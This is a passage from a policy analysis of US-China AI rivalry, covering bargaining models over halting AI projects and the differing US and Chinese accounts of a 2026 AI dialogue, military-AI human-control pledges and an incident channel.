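The outlook is more hopeful if the rival is uncertain about the future. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give one state overwhelming power, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be that state, and a 40 percent chance that Washington would then use the power against the rival. The combined danger is 10 percent. If American diplomacy and limits on military AI cut the last figure to 20 percent, the danger would fall to 5 percent, which might be enough to dissuade the rival from attacking first. But deciding not to attack is easier than accepting a demand to halt its AI project, because a rival that keeps the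 peace can continue the project as insurance.

The AI leader's growing advantage does not always make yielding worse than refusing, because a rival that refuses will also face a stronger opponent later. Suppose the rival would lose 20 by secretly halting its project today and 40 by refusing. The AI leader has an even chance of making another demand next year, when it could force a concession worth 60 from a rival that had halted its project. The rival's expected loss from yielding is therefore 20 plus half of 60, or 50. The table shows how its decision depends on how much its project would protect it next year if it refused now.

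| If the rival refuses and keeps its project | Concession the AI leader could force next year | Total cost of refusing | Total cost of yielding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project protects it well | 10 | 40 + 5 = 45 | 50 | Refuses |
| The project protects it badly | 50 | 40 + 25 = 65 | 50 | Yields |

A rival does better to bargain early if its own AI project would not protect it anyway. If it thinks it could still catch up, or that its project at least makes the AI leader cautious, it does better to refuse, however well the concession is hidden. This suggests that a rival would more readily accept inspectors and limits on particular uses of AI than a halt, because they take away less of its means of resisting the next demand.

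Analysts disagree about how fast the leader's advantage would grow. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research could produce overwhelmingly powerful AI within months or years, and that a rival such as Russia would not be comforted by assurances that the United States would use such a system peacefully. Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete control. If Mazarr is right, the rival has less reason to fear later demands, but the leader also has less power to force it to accept the first one. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the technology that strengthens the threat also makes the leader's promises harder to believe, which worsens Pauly's assurance dilemma. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect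 and stop violations.

### Two names for one dialogue

The United States and China have already used wording that each can read its own way, on a much smaller matter. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, each government published its own list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two things but called the first the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

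Asked about the new American name for artificial intelligence, a Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The reply did not confirm that China had agreed to use the term, but it avoided contradicting Trump, who wrote that Xi had seemed to like it. Two days later another Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump could tell Americans that Xi had accepted his term while Chinese officials went on using their own.

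Neither side had threatened the other over the name or given up anything of value, so the example shows only that the two governments will tolerate each other's versions when little is at stake. The difference can also last, because the two governments can hold the talks without settling it.

Later agreements have followed the same pattern. On 10 November Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after the Shenzhen summit, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times, Xi called more broadly for human control of AI. The commitment is easy to accept because it applies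 equally to both countries and lets each describe it in its own words. It would also be very hard to check, since outsiders can't see whether a person or a machine made a decision inside a military headquarters.

The summit took place three days after the new American chip restrictions, which China publicly opposed and threatened to counter. Washington kept the restrictions despite the warmth between the two presidents. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement on military AI, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that friendly talks do not prevent further pressure.

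The incident channel will need more precise wording than the dialogue did. In September Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The American and Iranian governments could put off deciding who controlled the Strait of Hormuz only until the next ship tried to pass. Washington and Beijing can likewise leave "incident" undefined only until an AI system in one country does something that alarms the other.
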